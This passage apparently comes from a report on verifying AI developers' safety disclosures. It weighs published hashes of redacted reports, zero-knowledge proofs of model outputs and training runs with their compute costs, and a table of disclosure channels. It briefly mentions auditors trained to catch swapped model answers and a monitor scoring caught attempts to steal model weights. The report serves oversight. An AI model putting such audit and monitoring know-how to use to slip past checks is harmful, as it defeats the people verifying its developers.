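Hashing costs almost nothing and would fit the existing laws well. California requires companies to keep redacted text for five years, but outsiders cannot tell whether a company has edited it in the meantime. If the company printed a hash beside each redaction, anyone who later received the text could check that it had not changed. METR could also publish the hash of an unredacted report, so that a committee given a confidential copy could confirm it was the same text. However, a hash cannot show that a document is true or complete, and it does not force the company to reveal anything.

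The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in December raise the question of whether hashes are still reliable. One of the unaffected US post-quantum standards depends on hash methods such as SHA-256, which is reassuring.

### Proofs about models

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company show outsiders that a calculation is correct while keeping its inputs secret. The company could publish the hash of a model's weights, then prove that the model with that hash gave a particular answer, without revealing the weights. This would expose the kind of swapped answer that Goyal and colleagues trained their auditors to detect.

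These proofs work but are slow. In 2024, "zkLLM: Zero Knowledge Proofs for Large Language Models" reported a system that could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, although the run itself would take about a second. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes and quick to check. At that speed, proving the answers to 1,000 test questions would take about 250 hours on one machine. A large company could easily afford that, but proving everything that thousands of agents do in a day would be far too expensive.

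Proofs about training take much more computation. Another 2024 system, Kaizen, needed about 15 minutes to prove a single training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. Frontier models are many thousands of times larger and train for a huge number of steps. Newer systems are faster, but a company still cannot realistically prove how it trained such a model.

Many proof systems also use elliptic curves, an older kind of cryptography, and Anthropic and OpenAI have not said whether their discoveries affect it. A company could choose a proof system based on hashes instead.

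Even if a proof were perfect and easy to produce, it would establish only narrow facts. It could show that a monitor caught 102 of 120 recorded attempts to steal a model's weights, but a person would still have to judge whether the attempts were realistic. A proof about a model also cannot show that an engineer had reported a weak point eight months earlier.

| Channel | Independence from the company | Leak risk | What the public gains | Readiness |
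|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details to a regulator | High, if free of political pressure | Medium, and one theft could expose several companies | A summary, and some chance of enforcement | In use |
| Confidential copy for legislators | High | Medium | A judgement by elected people, with limited expertise | Possible now |
| Supervised reading | Depends on who chooses the readers | Low to medium | Whatever readers may say afterwards | In use in lawsuits |
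| Evaluator inside the company | Medium, since access depends on the company | Medium | An expert conclusion and part of the evidence | In use |
| Managed access | High, if a law backs the inspectors | Low | Confirmation of specific facts | Rules exist for chemical weapons, not for AI |
| Sealed computer | High, if testers control the hardware | Low | A test score | Suitable for trials |
| Published hash | Needs no trusted checker | Very low | Proof that a text has not changed | Ready now |
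| Zero-knowledge proof | Needs no trusted checker | Very low | Proof of a narrow calculation | Small tests only |
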